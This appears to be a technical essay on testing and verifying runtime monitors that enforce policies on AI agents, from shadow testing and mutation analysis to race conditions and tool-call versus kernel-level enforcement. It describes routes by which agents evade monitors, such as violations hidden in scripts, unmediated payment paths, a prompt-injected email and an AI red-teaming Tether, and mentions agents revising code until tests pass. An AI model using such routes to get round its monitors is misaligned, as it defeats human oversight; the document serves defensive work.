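Shadow testing exposed seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification. One arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But AuthV1 uses milliseconds. If a policy allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon and a request arrives at 0.7 seconds past noon, AuthV1 denies the request. Without milliseconds, the new engine treats both times as noon and allows the request. Other mismatches involved rare cases of pattern matching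 and the representation of Unicode text.

The proof could not have caught any of these, because the implementation correctly followed a specification that was slightly wrong. The team found no mismatch caused by a proof or a tool. During this period they made several optimizations, proving each one correct before deploying it, and none changed an answer.

The eighth version agreed with AuthV1 on 10¹⁵ requests. AuthV2 took over in early 2024. The team kept AuthV1 running as the shadow for another month, found no differences, and then switched it off. AuthV2 reduced the average time per decision by 65%.

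### What 10¹⁵ clean samples show

Let *p* be the probability that the two engines disagree on a request. If requests are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If the production code and the model disagree on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* independent random tests find no mismatch is about *e*^(−*pn*). This equals 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, the tests would have had a better than 95% chance of exposing at least one mismatch, so after a clean run, 3/*n* is the 95% upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate.

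For 10¹⁵ requests the bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At a billion requests a second, that permits 3 × 10⁻⁶ mismatches a second, or about one every four days. AWS handles 10¹⁵ requests in under twelve days, and twelve days without a mismatch can't rule out mismatches that occur every four days. If the later month of shadow testing compared every request, it extended the period without a mismatch to about six weeks and lowered the bound to one mismatch every two weeks.

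The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but real ones come in batches, since a program may send the same request thousands of times. If every request came in a thousand identical copies, the 10¹⁵ samples would contain only 10¹² distinct requests. The bound would then allow a burst of a thousand wrong answers every four days.

It also assumes that future traffic resembles the traffic in the sample. A new service, or a customer who starts using an unusual kind of condition, can send requests unlike any that came before. The assumption fails completely for someone looking for a fault. If agents normally ask for less than 100 units, the 8-bit spending monitor could pass a shadow test of any length and then allow the first request for 200.

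The bound limits only disagreements between the engines, so it does not cover errors they share. If AuthV1 had a fault and the team copied it into the specification, both engines would give the same wrong answer.

The formula doesn't apply to Cedar's nightly tests. For 100 million tests it gives 3 × 10⁻⁸, but that would be a rate among generated inputs, which may be very different from the rate among real requests. Cedar's testing tool also chooses inputs partly based on which code earlier inputs reached, so they aren't independent. But generated tests can include requests that ordinary users rarely or never send. AuthV2's team fixed 13 differences found by generated tests before live traffic exposed another seven.

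## Bugs that parity tests and differential tests miss

A parity test runs two implementations on a fixed set of examples, while a differential test generates its inputs. (By this definition, the tests that Cedar's engineers call "parity" tests are differential tests.) A parity test for the spending limit might start with 60 units spent, request 30, 40, 41 and 100, and require both monitors to answer allow, allow, deny and deny. Such a test runs quickly, is easy to read, and keeps old faults from returning. But a programmer, or an AI agent that revises code until its tests pass, can end up with a program that is right on the examples and wrong elsewhere. A differential test makes that less likely, but only for the kinds of input its generator can produce.

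### Eleven translators, tested again

Several research groups have built translators that use language models to rewrite C programs in Rust. Each translator has its own check, such as a set of tests or a fuzzer, and its developers report the share of translations that pass. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 of these translators. In 25 of them, the model revises the Rust after running it on test inputs, but the developers of only six reported results on inputs that the revisions had not used. The developers of only one of the 34 had tried their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

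The developers of eleven systems had released runnable versions of both the original C and their Rust, so Hassnain retested all eleven. Scripts generated the inputs, ran both programs and compared every output, including exit codes, error messages and files. A difference counted only if the C program's behaviour was well defined on that input, which would have prevented R2C2's 23 false alarms. Hassnain then traced each difference to its cause in the Rust code and counted each cause as one defect.

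| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Defects | 160, in 126 translations |
| Defects that cause wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs | 93 |
| Defective translations that the system's own check had accepted | 86 |
| Accepted, and the check never compared the programs on an input that exposes the defect | 81 |
| Accepted, and the check ran such an input but compared only part of the output | 3 |

All eleven systems had released defective translations. The exact counts depend partly on judgment, because an AI assistant grouped the differences into defects. When an author labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels, they agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed twice about whether a case should count.

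Comparing two programs works when the test compares everything on the right input. FLOURINE's fuzzer had already rejected every defective file that Hassnain found among its translations. The inputs recorded for another system, ACTOR, exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Syzygy translated a compression program from C to Rust and reported that the translation passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. Given an empty file, the C program writes a short final block, but the Rust program writes nothing. The random tests could not find this difference because every input had at least 10 characters. ACTOR's translations often reject numbers that the C programs accept, such as " 12" with a leading space. His2Trans's 14 tests for a small text library never call a function that adds part of a string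 to a buffer. The Rust version of that function ignores the requested length, so asking it to add one character of "hello" adds all five.

A parity test can miss a bug even when its input was chosen to test a boundary. Fortran's ANINT rounds halves away from zero, whereas Python's `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number. Both turn 1.5 into 2, so a parity test that used 1.5 would pass, but ANINT turns 2.5 into 3 and `np.round` turns it into 2. In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate 50 code fragments containing ANINT or a related function, and it got an average of 34.5 wrong. Their tool has a language model try to prove each translation rule in Lean and look for a counterexample if the proof fails. This process exposed the rounding error and led to a corrected rule. They then proved that the rule's rounding formula is correct for all real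 numbers.

The size of a number can also determine whether random testing has any chance. Suppose the spending monitor uses 32-bit unsigned arithmetic and has recorded 60 units. The sum 60 + *a* wraps only if *a* is at least 2³² − 60. That leaves 60 possible requests, and each produces a stored total between 0 and 59, so the monitor wrongly allows it. If a test picks requests uniformly at random, the chance that one of them exposes the fault is

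*p* = 60 / 2³² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

and the chance that at least one of *n* requests does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Random requests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4% |
| 100 million | 75% |
| 214 million | 95% |

The 8-bit monitor also gets 60 requests wrong, but out of only 256, so a dozen random tests have a 96% chance of finding the fault. With 64-bit numbers, a hundred million random tests every night for a year would have about a one in 8 million chance of finding it.

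A single request for 2³² − 1 exposes the 32-bit fault, so generators should include the smallest and largest value of each type and the values on either side of every limit in the policy. Hassnain's scripts similarly use the ends of each range and the numbers next to powers of two. When the rule is simple enough, it is better to use an SMT solver to search for any request on which the monitor and the model differ. Some inputs are too large for ordinary tests, such as the string of more than 2³² characters that exposed one of the wrong translations R2C2 found.

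### Comparing too little

SACTOR translated a program that calculates poker odds, and the Rust version contained a function that returned "true" for every card. SACTOR's own test printed a failure message, but the test program then exited with code 0, which means success, and the check read only the exit code.

In another case, a Rust version of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of its developers' test file. The test sent the output to `/dev/full`, which behaves like a full disk, and compared only the exit status and the error message.

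A test that compares only the answers of two monitors can miss errors in the state they save. Suppose both monitors allow a request for 30 units, but the new one doesn't add them to its total. The old monitor now has 90 units on record and the new one has 60. If the test resets both monitors after every request, it will never find the fault. It should compare the saved state and the log entries as well as the answers.

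Testers sometimes deliberately ignore certain differences, such as those in timestamps, capital letters or the last digits of a decimal. This is called normalisation. Hassnain had to do this with RustMap's translations because the full-log comparison supplied with them showed a difference for every program. After normalising spaces, capitals and decimal precision, Hassnain found that 13 programs still gave different output.

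Normalising outputs before comparing them can also hide a real fault. RustMap's check on a translated compression program first passed the compressed file through a tool for recovering damaged files, then decompressed the result. The check passed, although every compressed file began with 5,000 zero bytes that the ordinary decompressor rejects. Rounding times to the nearest second would have hidden AuthV2's missing milliseconds, and converting names to lower case would hide a monitor that treats "Alice" and "alice" as the same user. Comparing the raw outputs first and recording what each normalisation rule removes helps catch these faults. A rule should stay only if the specification permits the difference it removes.

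### An assertion that never runs

A model checker explores a program's possible executions and reports success if none violates an assertion. It therefore also reports success if no execution reaches the assertion.

VERT, one of the tools that R2C2's developers compared it with, uses the model checker Kani to check each Rust function against a copy of the C function. In the released version, the test code runs the Rust function on the fixed value 12 and only then chooses 0 or 1 as the input to the C copy. This makes the comparison unreachable. VERT's records list 90 translations that passed this check within a limited search, but none of those runs reached the comparison. Hassnain found defects in 21 of the translations.

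One of them calculates hexagonal numbers. The C function returns *n*(2*n* − 1), but the Rust function adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*². For *n* = 3, the C function returns 15 and the Rust function returns 9. Repairing the assertion alone would not have exposed this fault, because the test code allows only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, and the two formulas agree for both.

VERT's other check is a fuzzer, but the released command only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with any. The records list all 48 defective translations that Hassnain found as having passed, but they don't show whether VERT's developers originally ran the fuzzer differently.

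An unreachable assertion can be detected by replacing it with one that is always false. If the tool still reports success, it never reached the assertion. Moon and Varshney damaged their proofs for a similar reason. A test should also report how many inputs it compared and fail if the number is zero.

### Testing one file and releasing another

FLOURINE's developers released the wrong file for 20 of the 286 "successful" translations that Hassnain tested. Each of these files was the model's first attempt, which the fuzzer had rejected, and the version that the fuzzer later accepted was missing from the release. Six of the 20 files contained defects.

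One of the six is supposed to pack four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. The Rust code shifts each byte before widening it to 32 bits. The shift operation it uses leaves an 8-bit value unchanged when the shift is 8, 16 or 24, so the function adds the four bytes instead of packing them. Given 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992 and the Rust function returns 337.

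The remedy is to run the acceptance tests on the exact file that will be released and record its cryptographic hash with the results.

Tests can also miss bugs because they run the right code in unrealistic conditions. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from Rust to Python. Their 2,621 unit tests missed a badly formed request that OpenAI's server rejected every time, forcing the Python version to use a different interface. They found the fault by running both complete agents on the same 80 tasks. At that stage the Python version completed 31.3% of the tasks and the original 47.5%, though this fault accounted for only a few percentage points of the difference.

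### Faults that depend on history or timing

In the 32-bit example, the number of requests the monitor gets wrong equals the amount already spent. If nothing has been spent, no request can cause a wraparound. So a differential test that starts each case with a fresh monitor and sends one request can't find the fault, however many cases it runs.

Sending two random requests in a row barely helps. The first must be for some amount *s* from 1 to 100, so that the monitor allows it, and the second must be one of the *s* largest numbers. The chance is

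(1 + 2 + … + 100) / 2⁶⁴ = 5,050 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A useful generator must produce sequences in which most requests succeed, with an occasional extreme value, and the test must compare the two monitors after every step. The test can still miss a fault that needs a longer history than the generator produces. If a monitor stores the number of past requests in 16 bits, the count returns to zero after 65,536 requests, and sequences of a hundred requests never reach that point. A proof by induction, like those Sistla and colleagues gave for Tether's policy, covers histories of every length.

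Other faults vary from one run to the next. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a program with a function that, on one path, never set its result. The function returned whatever was already in that memory, which was sometimes acceptable. The program passed 200 acceptance tests and then failed 607 times in a million. The fault in Monad's reserve check depended on the order in which parallel tasks ran. Repeating the same input may not reproduce such a fault, so testers need a tool that controls the order of the tasks and tries many orders. Filling unused memory with varying values helps expose faults like the missing result.

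### Planting faults to test the test

Mutation analysis measures how well a test detects bugs. Someone makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing ≤ with <, and checks whether the test fails. They repeat this with many different changes, and the score is the share that made the test fail.

The table shows five faults that someone might plant in a correct spending monitor with 60 units spent, 32-bit requests and a 64-bit sum.

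| Planted fault | Requests answered wrongly | Chance that a million random requests catch it |
|---|---|---|
| ≤ 100 becomes < 100 | 40 | 0.02% |
| 100 becomes 101 | 41 | 0.02% |
| *a* > 0 becomes *a* ≥ 0 | 0 | 0.02% |
| *s* + *a* becomes *s* − *a* | everything from 41 up | almost 100% |
| The sum uses 32 unsigned bits | the 60 largest | 1.4% |

A million random requests will probably catch only one of the five faults, while four chosen requests, for 0, 40, 41 and 2³² − 1, catch them all. The analysis also shows which tests are missing. If the test still passes when < replaces ≤, it needs a request that brings the total to exactly 100.

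Hassnain planted faults in translations that had agreed with the original C. The tests caught 91% of the faults in the one library from PtrTrans but only 20% in the utilities from C2SaferRust. Of the faults missed in the C2SaferRust utilities, 935 might have changed the program's behaviour, and 619 of those were in code that the tests never ran. Analysts need to leave planted changes that have no effect out of the count, such as replacing *a* > 0 with *a* ≥ 1 when *a* is a whole number.

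These rates affect how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a translation contains one fault, and that a test would catch that fault with probability *c*. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the fault is there is

(1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.91 this is 8%, but with *c* = 0.20 it is 44%, only slightly lower than before the test. The true figures are probably higher, because a fault that survived the developers' own tests is likely harder to find than a planted one. Hassnain's 160 defects are therefore best read as a minimum.

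Mutation analysis can't measure the risk of an error that both programs share, because it changes only one of them.

### Errors that both sides share

Comparing two programs won't reveal a mistake they share. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed writing critical software twice and testing the versions against each other, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers by hand. They assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

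Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more, with another carefully tested program supplying the correct answers. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time.

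If version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

Let *P*₀ be the chance that no version fails a test, and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does. Then two or more fail with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If versions failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would fail on about 127 tests in a million, but Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such tests.

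About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when precision is limited. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. These mistakes came from programmers having trouble with the same parts of the problem, not from an ambiguous specification.

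Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multiple versions, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs were small classroom exercises, written without a rigorous process and tested too little. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own studies, at least where the critics had published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether failures were independent, even though different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also found that failures were not independent.

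If two monitors are both wrong about a request, they give the same answer, because a monitor can only allow or deny. A differential test therefore can't detect the error. Another objection was that two versions may fail on the same input but give different wrong results, which a differential test would detect, but this can't happen with only two possible answers.

AI systems now write many of the programs that people compare. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle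 that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Changing the language didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs written in different languages, there were 146 in which both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those, both failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote among three versions still helped on average, reducing the mean number of failures per million from 387 to 131.

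Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% if the same model wrote all three. Failures coincided more often on edge cases, which are the inputs that matter most in a differential test. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a different model is a better source for a second implementation than a different prompt.

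The risk is greater if the model writing the tests has already seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from only the task description. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the code, so coverage didn't explain the difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

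Language models can copy a program's errors into its specification too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with a description of what it should do. In 185 cases, an automatic verifier confirmed that the incorrect program met the specification a model had written for it. The specification had copied the program's error in 111 of these cases and was too weak to rule the error out in the other 74. If one AI system writes both a monitor and its policy model, a proof that they match may also succeed when the monitor is wrong.

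If you ask one model for several specifications and take the most common answer, it can still be wrong. In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a wrong specification appeared 8 times in 30 attempts and the correct one 5 times. Dai, Liu and colleagues instead build two formal languages with differently shaped expressions, have the model write the specification in each, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On one set of problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct results rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. Using two languages makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake but doesn't rule it out.

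Agreement between two versions from one team needs the same caution. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy written in Python for enforcement and again in the policy language Rego for auditors. The two versions agreed on all 720 generated records of agent behaviour. If the records were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the disagreement rate below about 0.4%. That bound would not cover errors that the team wrote into both versions.

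Proving a theorem about the policy model can catch some errors that the model and the monitor share, because the proof doesn't depend on a second program. Trying to prove that the spending limit holds would expose arithmetic that wraps in both, but it wouldn't expose a rule that leaves out fees.

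## Checking the connection between the monitor and the system it guards

A monitor can give the same answer as a correct policy model on every request and still fail to protect the system. In the spending example, the adapter might give the monitor a false total, or the agent might have a second way to pay that bypasses the monitor. The surrounding code might also make a payment that the monitor denied, for instance because it treats a missing reply as permission. A proof about the monitor misses these faults because it covers only how the monitor gets from the facts it receives to its answer. Most comparison tests miss them too, because they give the monitor and the model the same facts and compare only their answers.

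### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

The main study of how verified systems fail in use is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examines three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers, which is hard to do correctly because servers crash and networks lose, repeat and reorder messages. It reports 16 faults, and the table shows where they were. "Interface code" is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, much as an adapter connects a monitor to real tool calls.

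| System | What its developers set out to prove | Specification | Verification tools | Interface code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | The servers act like one server and keep making progress | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | The servers act like one server | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | Nobody sees an effect without its cause | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The researchers read the code and specifications, guessed what might be missing, and tested their guesses. They also built a fuzzer that disturbed the network and the file system. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two. The search took more than eight months. They looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none.

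Of the 11 faults in the interface code, 5 were related to communication, 3 to the disk, and 3 to limits on size or memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its interface code sent updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. Verdi deleted its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data. After a restart, if Verdi failed to open the saved state for any reason, it assumed none existed, so a temporary error could make it carry on as if earlier operations had never happened. In a spending monitor, the same mistake would reset the total to zero.

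One of the 11 faults arose while verified code was running. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and a function generated from the proved source used more stack memory the further a server had fallen behind. It crashed when the gap exceeded 500,000 requests.

The worst tool fault was in IronFleet's build program, which stopped reading the verifier's output too early. If the underlying prover crashed, the build program missed the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted "false". The released version of IronFleet could trigger this fault on its own because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

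IronFleet's servers carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this behaviour off, the program still passed verification. In a payment system, such a gap could let the same payment go out twice. In Chapar, an assertion in an example program could never fail because the condition it tested was always true at that point.

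The developers confirmed every problem reported to them. IronFleet's developers did not consider the repeated requests a fault, because they knew of the gap and their definition of correctness did not cover it. They added a code comment to make this clear. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, and suggested repairs such as acknowledging each message.

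For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 faults, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented faults in the parts they covered. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no faults in its interface code. Its developers had proved that every message fits in a network packet, an assumption that was false in Verdi's code.

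### Faults in verified programs in 2026

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case, in which fuzzing a verified compression library exposed a fault in Lean's runtime. A Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. The author had removed the theorems and documentation so the agent would not assume the code was free of faults.

The runtime fault was a 64-bit version of the one in the 8-bit spending monitor. To reserve memory for *n* bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program then wrote far more data than the reserved space could hold. The fault in the unverified archive reader was that it used a size stated in a file without checking it against the file's real size.

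Lean's developers repaired the runtime within days. It now reports an out-of-memory error in this case, according to the release notes for version 4.29.1, published by Lean (2026) on 14 April. The developers also added checks to related calculations, so that any overflow there causes a crash instead of silent damage.

The fault that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July was in the proof checker itself, unlike the three tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found, which were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

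Openwall (2026) adds that the independent checker nanoda also accepted the disproof, apparently because of a separate fault. A second checker therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. The bogus proof that Trail of Bits published in September worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 contains the patch.

### Listing every route to an effect

To check complete mediation, someone has to list every route by which the agent could cause the effect that the policy limits. For spending, the list might include the payment tool, a card saved in a browser, a script that contacts the bank, a scheduled job, and another agent with its own permission to pay. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists four broad kinds of route: file access, running commands, network communication, and changes to stored state. Mediation can be split among several checkpoints, such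 as a gateway for tools and a proxy for network traffic, if together they cover every route. Moon and Varshney assume this full coverage in their proof.

A list of the actions a monitor must check has to include their side effects. Claude Code once required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted a simple network utility whose normal address lookups could carry secrets out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses this case and ten other real attacks on agents, and classes three of the eleven as failures of complete mediation. It classes the Claude Code case as excessive privilege instead, since the agent may not have needed such free use of commands.

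A safeguard can also be missing from some routes into a system. For instance, a product's web interface might apply a check that its developer interface leaves out. A reviewer should therefore test each interface separately, because a good result on one is no evidence about the others.

A tester can check much of this connection by replacing the monitor with one that denies everything, then attempting every action on the list. Any action that still takes effect has either bypassed the monitor or gone ahead despite a denial. The test is worth repeating with the monitor switched off, and again with one that never replies, because error-handling code is a likely place for a denial to get lost.

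### Removing the agent's credentials

Someone will probably overlook a route around the monitor, so the control layer should make such routes useless. If the bank accepts payments only with a key, and only the control layer holds that key, a script that contacts the bank directly can't pay. The agent must also be unable to read the key from a settings file, a log or the control layer's memory. Access to the payment tool must be restricted too, because a tool that holds the key and accepts requests from anyone would let the agent bypass the monitor.

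Ciliberto and colleagues build their design around this idea. In their travel example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. A program called the Airlock holds the 300 euros that the agency will earn and the passport needed for a visa. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can interact with the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each tool call runs, the Airlock checks a proof that the call respects the contract.

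If a malicious email contains instructions to send the passport to a stranger, the agent can request this from the Airlock, but it can't produce a valid proof. It also can't send the passport another way, because it never receives the contents. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email is malicious. This protection depends on the agent actually being isolated, so a reviewer should try to reach the network and the protected files from inside the agent's environment.

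### Two requests at the same time

Even when every route is covered and every key has been removed, the monitor can make a correct decision based on a fact that is about to change. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of its 100 units and sends two requests for 30 at almost the same time.

| Step | First request | Second request | Money actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor reads 60 | | 60 |
| 2 | | Monitor reads 60 | 60 |
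| 3 | 60 + 30 ≤ 100, so allow | | 60 |
| 4 | | 60 + 30 ≤ 100, so allow | 60 |
| 5 | Tool pays 30 | | 90 |
| 6 | | Tool pays 30 | 120 |

Each answer is right for the total the monitor read, yet spending has passed the limit. The record may also be wrong. If the program saves the total it calculated for each request, it saves 90 twice, and the monitor will then allow another 10.

The theorem about the model still holds because the model finishes each request before starting the next. A differential test that sends requests one at a time will never trigger the fault. Replaying the two decisions afterwards won't reveal it either, because the model also allows 30 when given a total of 60.

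The remedy is to set the money aside before paying. Write *r* for the amount reserved for payments that are still under way. The monitor now allows a request when

*a* > 0 and *s* + *r* + *a* ≤ 100,

and adds *a* to *r* as part of the same step.

| Event | *s* | *r* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | |
| First request for 30 | 60 | 30 | Allow, because 60 + 0 + 30 = 90 |
| Second request for 30 | 60 | 30 | Deny, because 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 |
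| First payment succeeds | 90 | 0 | |

The sum *s* + *r* never exceeds 100, because an allowed request keeps it within the limit, a successful payment moves money from *r* to *s*, and a failed payment only reduces *r*. Since no payment starts without a reservation, actual spending can't exceed *s* + *r*. The check and the reservation must happen in one indivisible step, for example under a lock. Otherwise two requests could both read *r* = 0, and the original fault would return.

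As Sankar and colleagues describe, LeanGuard records a reservation before it calls the tool and records the outcome afterwards as successful, failed or unknown. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and any quota it used, and does not retry the call automatically. In the example, a lost reply from the bank would leave 30 units reserved and only 10 available until someone found out whether the payment had gone through. That is inconvenient, but releasing the money too early could lead to overspending. For one of their two benchmarks, Sankar and colleagues use a stricter rule that denies any new call while an earlier one is unresolved.

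Each decision must also apply only to what the monitor considered. LeanGuard gives each snapshot of the system a revision, a short code computed from the data that the decision depends on. If a customer has to confirm an action, the confirmation can be used only once, and only for that action with those arguments at that revision. Approval to pay 30 units therefore can't be used to pay 40, or to pay 30 twice. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence, so an email claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the decision.

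### Testing the adapter on its own

An adapter is often small enough to test thoroughly without the monitor. Fonseca and colleagues did this with Verdi by connecting small test programs directly to its interface code and leaving out the verified part. The programs checked what the proof had assumed, such as whether messages arrive intact and whether the log survives a crash, while a fuzzer repeated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and simulated system errors. These tests, together with some tests of the specifications and tools, detected 13 of the 16 faults. They missed the verified function that ran out of stack memory, the assertion that could never fail, and a verifier that reported no errors when a user interrupted it.

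Adapters for AI agents have faults too. On the customer-service tasks, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because its adapter mishandled the precision of prices. These faults were safe because LeanGuard denies a call when it can't establish the facts. On the other benchmark, it stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and almost half of those were general shell commands.

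Tether's adapter infers what such commands do from the requests they make to the operating system. A program can copy a file in many ways, for instance with a copy command, through a chain of several programs, or by having the operating system move the data directly. If the adapter misses one of these, a copy of a Sensitive file keeps its Public label, and the proven policy allows the agent to upload it.

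To test for this, Sistla and colleagues generate random data flows whose correct translation they already know. One might take a Sensitive inventory through a temporary file into a report and then upload the report. The test runs each flow in two ways:

1. It gives the known list of actions directly to the policy core, which denies the upload.
2. It turns the same flow into a script, choosing a random mechanism for each step. The script runs in the sandbox, the adapter infers a list of actions, and the policy core judges that list.

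Both runs use the same policy and the same starting labels, so a difference in the decision suggests a fault in the adapter. Each flow has to end with an action that the policy guards, such as the upload, because otherwise a missing label might never change a decision. The test can cover only the mechanisms its developers thought to include, and they may well have forgotten the same mechanism in both the adapter and the test.

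Sistla and colleagues therefore also asked an AI agent to try to defeat Tether in ten tasks. Against the first version, 40% of the attacks succeeded. The fuzzing and the attacks exposed several gaps, such as failing to track files with more than one name, and after two rounds of repairs no attack succeeded. That result comes from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and covers only the kinds of action Tether is designed to handle. Some ways of moving data avoid the system calls that Tether records, so Tether blocks them entirely.

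The adapter also makes mistakes in the safe direction. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the adapter assumes that data passed between them, even if none did. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 17 involved commands that only opened a protected file, for example while searching a whole disk.

### Watching tool calls or the operating system

LeanGuard checks tool calls, while Tether monitors what a command does to the operating system. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two places to enforce a policy. ActPlane runs inside the Linux kernel and tracks the agent's process and all its descendants. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. A monitor that checks only tool calls may miss a commit made by a script, because it checks only the request to run the script.

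The researchers took 38 rules from real software projects and had an AI agent write five runs for each, two that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. The violations happened directly in a tool call, inside a script, or inside another file that looked harmless. A run counted as correct if a violating agent went on to comply, or if the system let a compliant agent finish without wrongly interfering.

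| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| Tracking data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |
| ActPlane without explanations to the agent | 27 | 75 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three systems that watched tool calls detected 34–40%. Those three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost no violations hidden in other files. Sistla and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude Code's Auto Mode, which missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

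The table also shows how much agents' compliance depends on the explanations they receive. Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of violations, but agents complied after fewer than a third of those detections. The scores are therefore more useful for judging how well ActPlane helps agents follow project rules than for judging how well it enforces a hard limit, where the forbidden action must never happen.

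Most of ActPlane's remaining errors came from rules that an AI model had translated too narrowly or too broadly. One round of corrections raised detection to 94.7%, but Zheng and colleagues measured this on the same runs that had prompted the corrections, so detection might be lower on new runs. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by 6.5%.

ActPlane's "block" response refuses an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the program afterwards, and "notify" only advises the agent. For a payment or an upload, only "block" is certain to act in time. ActPlane also recognizes some actions by the name of the program that performs them, so it can miss the same action when a different program performs it. It still detects that program's file writes and network connections.

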